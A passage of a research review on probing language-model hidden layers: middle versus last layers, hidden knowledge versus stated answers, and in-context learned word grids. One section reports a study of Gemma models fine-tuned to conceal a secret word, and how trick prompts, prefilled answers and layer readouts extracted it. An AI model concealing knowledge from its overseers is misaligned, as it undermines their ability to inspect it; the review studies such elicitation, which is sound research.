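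Another of their results suggests that averaging over tokens can hide as much information as choosing a poor layer. Accuracy at recognising emotions with Gemma-2-2B rose from 70% to 90% when the encoder received each token's state separately instead of an average. This matters for learned pairs because the link may be present at only one or two tokens.

### How late layers turn content into a prediction

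The usual explanation for the last layer's weakness is its narrower task of predicting the next token. Information that doesn't help with this task can shrink or become mixed with the prediction. Consistent with this, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that linear probes for sentiment work best in middle layers and get worse towards the end. It also notes that the mathematical arguments that concepts should form straight directions apply only to the last layer, so they can't explain why the probes work so well in earlier layers.

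Lei and Cooper's study of chemical elements offers more direct evidence. Their probes could read atomic numbers from middle layers, well before the layers where vocabulary projection revealed them. The probes also did well on the last layer, so that layer still contained the fact the prompt asked for.

The model did seem to lose other facts. Lei and Cooper gave it prompts about an element's atomic number and trained probes to predict the element's group, which is its column in the periodic table. Up to the middle layers, these probes did as well as probes trained on prompts that asked for the group, but they did much worse in the late layers.

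The wording of the prompt also mattered. After "The group of Mg is", the next token is the fact itself, whereas the answer to "What is the group of Mg?" is likely to begin with a word such as "The". The probes' scores for the group fell sharply in late layers when the prompt was a question, especially in smaller models, and fell much less when it was an unfinished statement. In both experiments, the late layers kept the information needed to predict the next token, while other facts became harder to read.

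Information that is harder to read from the last layer may still be there. For example, an element's atomic number determines its group, so a state that contained only the atomic number would be enough to work out the group. But a linear probe would fail to read the group from that state. Neon, sodium and argon have atomic numbers 10, 11 and 18 and belong to groups 18, 1 and 18, and no straight line fits those three points.

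The study covered only 50 elements and one family of models. Each element appeared in 11 wordings, and Lei and Cooper don't say whether they put all of an element's wordings in either the training data or the test data. If they didn't, a probe could have identified magnesium in the test data and output the group it was paired with in training. The drop in the late layers might then mean only that individual elements are harder to identify there.

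For a learned pair, the explanation suggests that it matters what comes next. If the target follows the cue directly, the last layer should contain it, because the target is the prediction. Middle layers should have a greater advantage for associations that the next token doesn't require. (Prediction may also change how similar the two items' states are, which is a separate question.)

### When the change happens

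If late layers convert content into predictions, the conversion may happen very near the end. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which the model names an object from a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The prompt starts with up to 48 example descriptions, each paired with its word. The objects came from a database of 1,854, and the main results are for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

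At each layer, Xu and colleagues found the directions that accounted for 95% of the variation between the states for different objects. These directions changed quickly from layer to layer until about layers 36 to 40 and changed little after that, so most of the structure had formed by mid-depth.

The number of directions rose sharply in the middle layers. This is consistent with the finding that middle layers compress, because the dip in entropy concerns the tokens of a single prompt, while this rise concerns the differences between prompts. A model can have one dominant direction within each prompt and still separate a large number of prompts in many directions.

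The structure also depended less on which examples the prompt contained as the number of examples increased, up to about 24. Xu and colleagues compared how similar the objects' states were to one another after different sets of examples, and these patterns of similarity agreed more closely when the sets were larger.

To test how late in the model the structure still matters, they replaced the description in the prompt with a different one, then restored only the part of the state that the middle and late layers share. Restoring it at layer 42 recovered 98% of the log-probability that the right word had lost. Restoring it at layer 78 still recovered 82%, but the effect fell sharply after that. The differences between a middle layer and the last one may therefore arise mostly in the final two layers. Measuring every layer would show whether they do.

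The method is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. It looks for linear patterns that vary a lot and are shared by several layers, so it's good at finding persistent structure but could miss information present in only one layer. The effects were also weaker in smaller models.

### Predicting brain recordings

Middle layers also tend to predict human brain activity best. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In most of them, researchers gave people and a model the same text, speech or images, fitted a linear map from the model's hidden states to the brain responses, and measured how well the map's predictions correlated with the recordings.

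Most text models did best in their middle layers. Antonello and Cheng, in one of the reviewed studies, suggest that earlier layers build up the meaning of the text and later layers turn it into a prediction, which is similar to the usual explanation for the last layer's weakness. The states that best matched the brain came mainly from the middle layers, where the meaning is built up.

There are several exceptions:

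- LLaMA models reached their peak in fairly early layers and then declined slowly, while OPT models peaked at about three quarters of their depth.
- The encoder of the speech model Whisper kept improving with depth.
- Two models that handle both images and text, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, matched the brain best in their late layers.

The studies also used different recordings, brain regions and methods, and López-Cardona and colleagues read each one and judged whether it supported the rule. The general tendency is therefore more reliable than any exact depth.

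A linear map may also do well just because the states give it more features to use. When Lin and colleagues, also in the review, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the apparent benefit of larger models shrank or even reversed. The length of the states can't directly explain why some layers do better than others, since it is the same in every layer of a model. But Antonello and Cheng found that states which vary in more independent ways match the brain better, and this could account for part of the middle layers' advantage. The brain results therefore don't settle whether the last layer has lost information, since they too depend on what a linear map can read.

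### Models and tasks whose best layer is late

Vision models are the clearest exception to the advantage of middle layers. Skean and colleagues tested five on recognising objects in photographs. Performance kept improving up to the last layer in ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, and peaked in the middle only in AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image. They conclude that learning to predict the next piece of the input causes the peak at mid-depth.

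The training objective seems to affect which layer works best, but it doesn't determine this by itself. BERT is trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, and its middle layers still beat the last. BEiT is trained in a similar way, to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, but its last layer was the best.

Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 vision models on 18 sets of images and found that the best place to read from was most often in the final layer, but usually inside the feed-forward part rather than in the hidden state that leaves the layer. Reading the final layer at that point gave 42% of the available improvement on average, compared with 32% for choosing the best layer and reading its hidden state. Other parts of the last layer can therefore be useful even when its hidden state is weak.

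The best place to probe also depended on the data. When the researchers trained probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones, it moved to earlier layers as the corruption got heavier. The last layer may therefore be adequate for data like the probe's training data but do worse than earlier layers on data that differs from it.

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites evidence from language models that shallow layers are enough for simple tasks, while more abstract tasks need deeper layers. Even where middle layers are better on average, the last layer can be best on a single task, as it was in Qwen3-8B on one of the eight similarity tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that models need their full depth to generate text.

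## Do middle layers contain associations that the model fails to state?

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the right answer in its hidden states. To test this, researchers try to read the answer from the hidden states and compare the score with that of the model's own output on the same task. The result depends heavily on how they elicit the output.

### Measuring hidden knowledge

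In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a question as the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbf{1}\{S(q,a) > S(q,w)\}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $A$ contains the correct answers and $W$ the plausible wrong ones. $S$ can be any score computed from the model, such as a token probability or the output of a probe. $A$ may contain several wordings of the same answer, because a model that knows the capital of Hungary should accept both "Budapest" and "the city of Budapest". Here are some invented scores:

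| Answer | Correct? | Token probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucharest | No | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Budapest | Yes | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Vienna | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The city of Budapest | Yes | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Prague | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. By token probability, "Budapest" ranks above Vienna and Prague, and "the city of Budapest" ranks above only Prague. That puts three of the six pairs in the right order, so $K$ is 0.5. The probe orders every pair correctly except "the city of Budapest" and Bucharest, so its $K$ is 5/6, or about 0.83.

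By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge when a score that uses its hidden states has a higher average $K$ than every score that uses only its token probabilities. In the example, the gap is 33 percentage points, or 67% of the lower score. Gekhman and colleagues report gaps relative to the lower score, which makes the same percentage-point difference look larger when the lower score is small.

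Most other studies use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect score is 1. The 89% and 96% that Villuri and colleagues measured in their logic task are AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.96.

$K$ compares answers to the same question, whereas AUROC usually pools the answers to all questions, so a score can have a high AUROC just by being lower for hard questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly three times out of four and a hard question correctly once out of four. If every answer to the easy question scores 0.9 and every answer to the hard one scores 0.1, the AUROC is 0.75, even though right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

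### Answers that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they took the greedy answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the right answer if it was missing. A different language model marked the answers. The researchers then computed three scores from the output:

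- the probability of the answer's text
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when a prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks for a verdict

The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, most of which the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer for each. This training set was meant to make the probe distinguish right answers from wrong ones, rather than familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

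The probe beat the best output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Token probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. $K$ depends only on this ranking, not on how high the scores are. The probe's top answer, "Volvo Buses", scored only 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

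For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. In 7.2% of questions, the model had also given that answer a probability below 1%. A probe that had only learned to recognise likely answers would have ranked these answers near the bottom, so this probe must have learned something else.

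Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, so the probe could often pick out a correct answer that the model hadn't generated.

The definition requires hidden states to outperform every possible output score, but the experiment tested only three. P(True) was always the best of these, and it accounts for Llama's small gap, since the other two scores trailed the probe by considerably more. A better output score might narrow the gaps further. The probe was also trained on labelled questions, unlike the output scores. The researchers chose the best layer from the whole network, so their result shows a gap between hidden states and output, but not necessarily between the middle layers and the last.

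### Listing the options

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*. They tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. They based their internal score on the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions.

They compared it with two ways of reading a choice from the output. Cloze scoring measures the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question. Lettered scoring shows the model all the options, labelled A, B, C and so on, and compares the probabilities of the letters.

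On three tests of general knowledge (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU), the hidden-state direction was less accurate than the best lettered score in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. It was more accurate than cloze scoring in 34 of the 36. The models would therefore appear to have hidden knowledge in almost every case if their output were measured only by cloze scoring, but in no case if it were measured by the best lettered score.

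Cloze scoring can rank a wrong answer in a common phrase above a right answer in an unusual one, because the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as its truth. Having the model answer with an option's letter removes this problem and lets it compare the options. The hidden states may have outperformed cloze scoring because cloze scoring measured the model's knowledge badly.

The direction's simplicity doesn't explain why it did worse than the letters. A logistic-regression probe did no better than the direction, and a gap of 8.2 to 12.8 points remained when the researchers used 200 labelled questions instead of 50. A non-linear probe might still do better.

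The fourth test, TruthfulQA, was an exception. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, and the direction outperformed the output on them in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. The direction had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B.

A direction computed from the answers alone, without the questions, kept 96% of the accuracy. It also worked on separate true and false statements without retraining. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the hidden states mostly reflect whether the answer's text is true, and that the outputs of larger models come to match them. If so, the original result shows a kind of hidden knowledge, but it isn't evidence of a hidden link from cue to target, since the direction hardly needs the cue.

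### When a threshold hides the answer

A model's token scores can contain the answer even when its text doesn't, as Villuri and colleagues showed with a logic task. Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES because its score for YES was always higher than its score for NO.

Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers fitted this single threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples moved the average difference close to zero and largely preserved the order of the conclusions.

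The hidden states added little information beyond the token scores, and they added less in larger models. The probe's AUROC exceeded that of the scores by 0.076 at 0.6 billion weights, 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. Even a small addition can be useful, though, as a probe correctly judged 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-weight model misjudged.

The gap between the probe and the token scores was widest on a task that the model could only partly do. Qwen3-0.6B read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judged a statement about where the ant ended up. The wrong positions came from other lists, so the statement alone didn't reveal whether it was right. For lists of two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.70 for the probe and 0.59 for the token scores. For four to six moves, it was 0.58 and 0.54, which suggests that the model had hardly worked out the position.

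A new threshold can't fix every output either. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, one ordering of the options produced an AUROC of 0.03, meaning the token scores ranked the conclusions in almost exactly the reverse order. The scores still separated conclusions that followed from those that didn't, but the model had matched them to the wrong letters.

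A badly placed threshold also can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*. $K$ compares scores for the same question, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change $K$.

Villuri and colleagues more broadly criticize experiments in which the model writes its own answers. When models wrote the conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. In one comparison with the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.95 for the text features and 0.82 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible without a probe. This weakens some earlier claims that hidden states reveal errors. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, also found that earlier results held only in part and were hard to extend to model-generated text.

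### What hidden states add to other predictors

Many of the 2026 studies predict whether the model's answer will be right, which is easier than finding the right answer. A hidden state could show that the model is about to guess without containing any information about the right answer. These studies are still useful here because they measure how much of what a probe finds is also available from the question or the output.

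*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that, before a model wrote anything, probes on its hidden states could separate questions it could answer from ones it couldn't. The AUROC was 0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 in Gemma 4 31B, with the best layer at 50% to 69% of the depth. Question length gave at most 0.58 and topic popularity at most 0.60. But neither baseline measures the model's own confidence, so the figures don't show that the output lacked the information.

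*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used stronger baselines, including one trained on the words of the question. On a set of 784 questions, hidden states improved predictions of whether Qwen3-1.7B's answers were correct by only about 2 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA.

Kazei also predicted whether a model that lacked the right answer would refuse or make one up. Using hidden states improved this prediction by 7.4 points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen, the last layer worked best, and the probe's direction there favoured the token "as", which begins nearly all of Qwen's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). The probe had therefore detected how the response would begin. The refusals also didn't seem to conceal right answers, because Qwen mostly gave wrong ones when Kazei pushed the hidden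 states away from refusal.

Question difficulty is another common explanation for a probe's success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic problems, before the model had stated a conclusion. It predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with only 0.52 for the model's confidence in its tokens.

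On another 1,164 questions, however, confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but this estimate was too uncertain to establish a gain. Comparing two answers to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation, and the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of this information was already in the text.

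*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) accounted for question difficulty by using probes on other models. If a probe on Llama's hidden states can predict whether Qwen will answer correctly, it must rely on information about the question, because it has no access to Qwen's states. Across full sets of questions, such probes predicted a model's correctness about as well as probes on that model's own states.

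But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that one would fail usually predicted that the other would too. On the questions where they differed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The advantage for facts appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth. This is consistent with the models retrieving stored facts, which differ from one model to another. The study compared hidden states only with other hidden states, so it doesn't show that the output lacks this information.

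*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) compared middle layers with the output. The probe's task was to predict how low a probability a model would assign to each actual next token in Wikipedia text. Across 14 models, the probe's correlation fell by 60% on average after controlling for the model's confidence (the probability of its top token) and the length of the hidden state.

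Carmichael then removed whatever a small network could predict from the last layer's hidden state. This is one of the few direct tests of whether an earlier layer contains information that the last one lacks. In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.29 with the first control and to 0.14 with the second. After both controls, a correlation of 0.16 remained in Mistral 7B, but none remained in Llama 3.1 8B. These two models have the same number of layers, heads and dimensions, so differences in training probably matter as well as architecture. The remaining signal concerns the quality of predictions in ordinary text, and it may be weak evidence about stored pairs.

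Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built the most complete baseline. It combined the prompt, the text of the answer, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then added hidden states from a layer at 70% of the depth and measured the change in AUROC:

| Task | Model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
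| Naming an identifier | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Naming an identifier | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states alone did best when models had to name the catalogue number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness from its description, but they also added least on this task. An answer counted as wrong if the number didn't exist, which could largely be predicted from the number itself, with an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. The task didn't check whether the number matched the description, so it hardly tested the link between cue and target.

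Hidden states added more on the multiple-choice questions, with a gain of 0.0596 when the baseline included only the option Llama chose. Llama usually explained its choice, and the gain fell to about 0.038 when the researchers included the whole explanation instead.

The evidence is less certain in a smaller study, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicted where a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in 135 families of physics questions. Hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772 over a combined baseline, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. A baseline using only the spread of the model's probability over tokens reached 0.727. The probe's lead over this baseline was 0.033, also within the margin of error.

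### Where the findings conflict

Many of these results disagree only because the researchers compared hidden states with different baselines. For example, Llama 3.2 3B had the strongest correctness signal in Kazei's study, which compared the hidden states with the wording of the question. In Carmichael's study, which removed what the model's confidence could explain, it was one of the models with almost no signal left. Both results could be right if Llama's confidence already reflects whether it knows the answer. Adding that confidence to Kazei's baseline would test this, although the two studies also predict different things and Kazei used an instruction-tuned version of the model.

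The conflict between Gekhman and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues is harder to explain, because both studies asked the models to judge answers as well as produce them. Hidden states did better than the best output score in all 12 comparisons in Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out*, but worse in all 36 of Armstrong and colleagues' comparisons on knowledge tests.

The kind of question is one possible reason. *Inside-Out* used obscure facts that the models usually got wrong, with candidates drawn from the models' own wrong answers. A probe may be able to detect a weak trace of an obscure fact that hardly affects the model's verdict. This would fit the ant task, where the gap was widest when the model could only partly solve the problem.

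The question format may also matter. P(True) presents one answer at a time, while a lettered list lets the model compare several. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test the sampled answers in lettered lists; if they had, the output's accuracy might have matched the probe's. Hidden states seem to sometimes contain more information about an answer than the usual output scores show, but how much more will remain uncertain until someone runs both output tests on the same obscure facts. For common knowledge, there may be no difference.

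The most informative experiment on a learned pair would keep the cue fixed and rank the possible targets, so that differences in difficulty between cues couldn't improve the results. It would compare the middle-layer probe with token probabilities, P(True) and choices from a lettered list. It would also run the same probe on the last layer, because information missing from the answer can still be present there.

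### A secret word

In most of these experiments, nobody knows for certain whether the model has the association. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, avoided this problem by training the association into the model. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each on conversations in which the model gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile". The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

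The models learned to give good hints, but none revealed its word when asked directly. The researchers applied vocabulary projection to layer 32 of 42, slightly beyond the middle layers as defined here. They averaged each token's probability over the model's whole response, excluded tokens the model had written, and took the token with the highest average as their guess at the word.

They repeated this with ten prompts for each model, and compared it with several methods that used only the output:

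| Method | Models whose word it found at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Prompts written to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, as in "My secret word is" | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Vocabulary projection, top token | 35% |
| Vocabulary projection, top five tokens | 75% |

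For the model whose secret word was "smile", the projected probability of that word peaked at around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. This is a clear case of a layer containing a word that later layers suppress. However, the projection's top token was correct in only 16.5% of individual attempts. The figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose layer 32 after seeing that secret words often appeared there.

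The model didn't reveal the word when asked directly, but another model could usually work it out from the hints. If researchers wrote the start of the model's answer at the right moment, the model also often completed it with the word. Whether this counts as hidden knowledge under the definition in *Inside-Out* therefore depends on which prompts the output scores may use. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with three kinds of secret, found that reading the layers helped, but the best methods used only the output.

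## Does the model use what can be read from its layers?

Hidden states can contain information that has no effect on the model's answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls information "deployable" in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "inert" if it doesn't. Information is "flexibly deployable" if the model can also use it in contexts unlike the one where it was learned.

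A probe could find the target of a learned pair in the model's state at the cue even if the model couldn't use the link between them. The most direct tests use prompts that teach a model a whole network of pairs at once.

### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving one square up, down, left or right at each step, and gave the model only the list of words they passed. After each word, the model should predict one of that word's neighbours on the grid. In other versions the words formed a honeycomb or a ring, and for the ring the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

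The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. At each layer, the researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After about 1,400 tokens of context, the plot for layer 26 looked like the grid. In the ring version, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as one would expect from their meanings. By about layer 26, they were on opposite sides of the plot, as they were on the ring.

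Layer 26 is slightly past the middle layers as defined here, but the researchers could also plot the ring at layer 10 in the instruction-tuned version of the same model and at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

A layout learned from context doesn't always replace the one learned in training. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions in the model's states at layer 21 still showed the usual order of the week, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context the model's predictions followed the scrambled ring, so the most prominent pattern in its states didn't determine its answers.

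### Measuring the layout

Dirichlet energy measures how far apart neighbours are:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average hidden state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It would also be low if all the words had similar states, so Lepori and colleagues divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words.

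Another measure is distance correlation, the correlation between the distance separating two words' states and the number of steps between the words on the map. Energy depends mainly on neighbouring words, while distance correlation also depends on whether words far apart on the map have states that are far apart.

Suppose four words form a line, apple–bird–car–sand, and each hidden state is a single number:

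| | apple | bird | car | sand | Energy ÷ total | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14/20 = 0.70 | −0.2 |
| Long context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 1 |

With the short context, the squared distances between neighbours are 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14. With the long context they are 1, 1 and 1. The total over all six pairs is 20 in both cases.

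Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours. They found that the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly, and concluded that the model first learns the layout and then uses it to predict the next word.

They considered whether the model might just be copying neighbours from earlier in the prompt. If so, its accuracy should depend on how likely a word is to have appeared already. With $n$ words and a context of length $l$, they put this probability at

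$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For 50 words and a context of 100 tokens, the probability that a word has appeared at least once is about 87%, and the probability that it has appeared at least twice is about 60%. Llama's accuracy followed neither probability curve, rising slowly at first and then quickly. But both curves assume that copying works perfectly after a word has appeared once or twice. Models often need more repetitions than that even for a single repeated pair, so a copying mechanism that grows stronger with repetition could still explain the results.

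The researchers also changed the hidden state of the last word so that it matched another word's average along the two main directions. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the change. On the grid, the figures were 57% and 17%. Matching three directions raised the rates to 77% on the ring and 68% on the grid. A random change had almost no effect.

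These directions therefore influence the next word, but Park and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it doesn't show that the model uses a map. Moving the state for "apple" towards the average for "sand" may simply make the model treat "apple" as "sand" and copy what followed "sand" earlier.

### A delay of a few tokens

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use such a layout for anything else. They ran instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion on square grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The hidden states generally came to match the layout as the context grew, although in some cases the match later faded.

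The first experiment compared immediate with delayed prediction. In the immediate version, the walk began the model's own answer, so the next token it wrote was the next step of the walk. In the delayed version, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next step in its reply, so a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the prediction.

The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the immediate version but struggled in the delayed one, even when the context was extended to 1,500 tokens. In the delayed version, the hidden states contained the layout during the walk, but the models could hardly use it a few tokens later. Both measures of the layout during the walk were about as good as in the immediate version and, if anything, slightly better.

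### A rule that needs the map

The second experiment followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down". If "wing" is two squares below "city", the right answer to "city" is "wing". The prompt usually gave ten examples, and the model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The words' positions are random, so their meanings don't help predict the answer.

All four models did poorly. Their best results, about 40%, were on the four-by-four grid for rules that moved one or two squares down. For one-step rules, a model could do nearly as well by naming any word it had seen next to the query. This strategy would be right about 33% of the time on the four-by-four grid, 31% on the five-by-five grid, and 52% to 53% on the lines.

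That strategy fails for two-step rules, because the right answer never appears next to the query, but elimination could help. On a four-by-four grid, only eight words have another word two squares below them, and the researchers used six of those pairs as examples. Excluding the query, that leaves three words that aren't in the examples, two of which are in the bottom half of the grid. Guessing randomly among these three would be right a third of the time, so even 40% is weak evidence that the models used the map.

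To check whether the rule was too hard, Lepori and colleagues wrote out the map in the prompt, giving each word's coordinates, and left the rest of the task unchanged. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid. The models could therefore often learn the rule and apply it to a map when the map was written in the prompt.

The researchers then measured the energy of the hidden states for the words in the examples. It was higher than for the same words in the walk, so these states matched the layout less well. This suggests that learned information can be inert in two ways. A model may fail to use what a state contains, or fail to carry the information to the tokens where it would be useful. The second seems to explain at least part of the failure here.

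Giving a model three completed rounds of the task first, to show how the walk and the examples were related, didn't help. Longer walks didn't help either.

Lepori and colleagues chose the length of each walk by the distance correlation in the last and third-to-last layers, so their analysis leaves the middle layers largely untested. The layer at which a layout forms could also affect whether the model can use it. Attention at each layer can read only what earlier tokens held after the previous layer. If a word's position in the layout first appears at layer 26, it can influence later tokens only from layer 27 onwards, which leaves few layers for applying a rule. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the information available to earlier layers might partly solve the problem.

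They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of these did much better than the open models at applying rules to lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. With the map written out, both Gemini models scored almost perfectly.

When asked to describe the layout behind a walk, the Gemini models often, but not always, recognised a grid of the right size. An answer counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. The models' accuracy on the rules improved but remained imperfect when they were told the grid's size and that the rule moved words from one position to another.

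Written reasoning didn't consistently help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but turning off reasoning in Flash sometimes raised Flash's accuracy substantially. The hidden states of these models aren't public, so we can't tell from their errors whether they had a map and didn't use it or had no map. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

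### Copying can draw the same map

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation of the original experiment. An induction circuit copies what followed the same word earlier in the walk. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours on the grid, so the circuit always produces a valid step without needing a map of the grid.

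Arditi reproduced the grid experiment in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy reached about 90%, and then switched off attention heads:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | visible |
| 32 chosen at random from the other heads | about 85% | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% | still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30% | disrupted |

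Without the induction heads, the grid was still visible, but the model lost most of its accuracy. The model therefore needs more than a visible grid to predict well.

Arditi traces the layout itself to the circuit's previous-token heads, which mark each word with the one before it. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's state then contains the word itself plus a mixture of its neighbours:

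$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $e_i$ is the original vector of word $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and applied this step once. A plot of the vectors showed no structure before the step and showed the grid afterwards.

The same thing happens with three words on a line, A–B–C. If their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every pair is 1.41 apart. Mixing turns them into (1, 1, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 1). B is now halfway between A and C, 0.71 from each, and A and C are still 1.41 apart. The line appears even though each word's vector was mixed only with those of its immediate neighbours.

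The individual hidden states in Llama fit this explanation. When "math" came after "plane" or "egg", its state tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word.

Copying would also explain the effect of delay. In the immediate version of Lepori and colleagues' task, the current token is the last word of the walk, so an induction head can find what followed that word earlier in the walk. After a delay, the current token is a formatting token that never appeared in the walk. Success in the immediate version is therefore not good evidence that the model used the layout.

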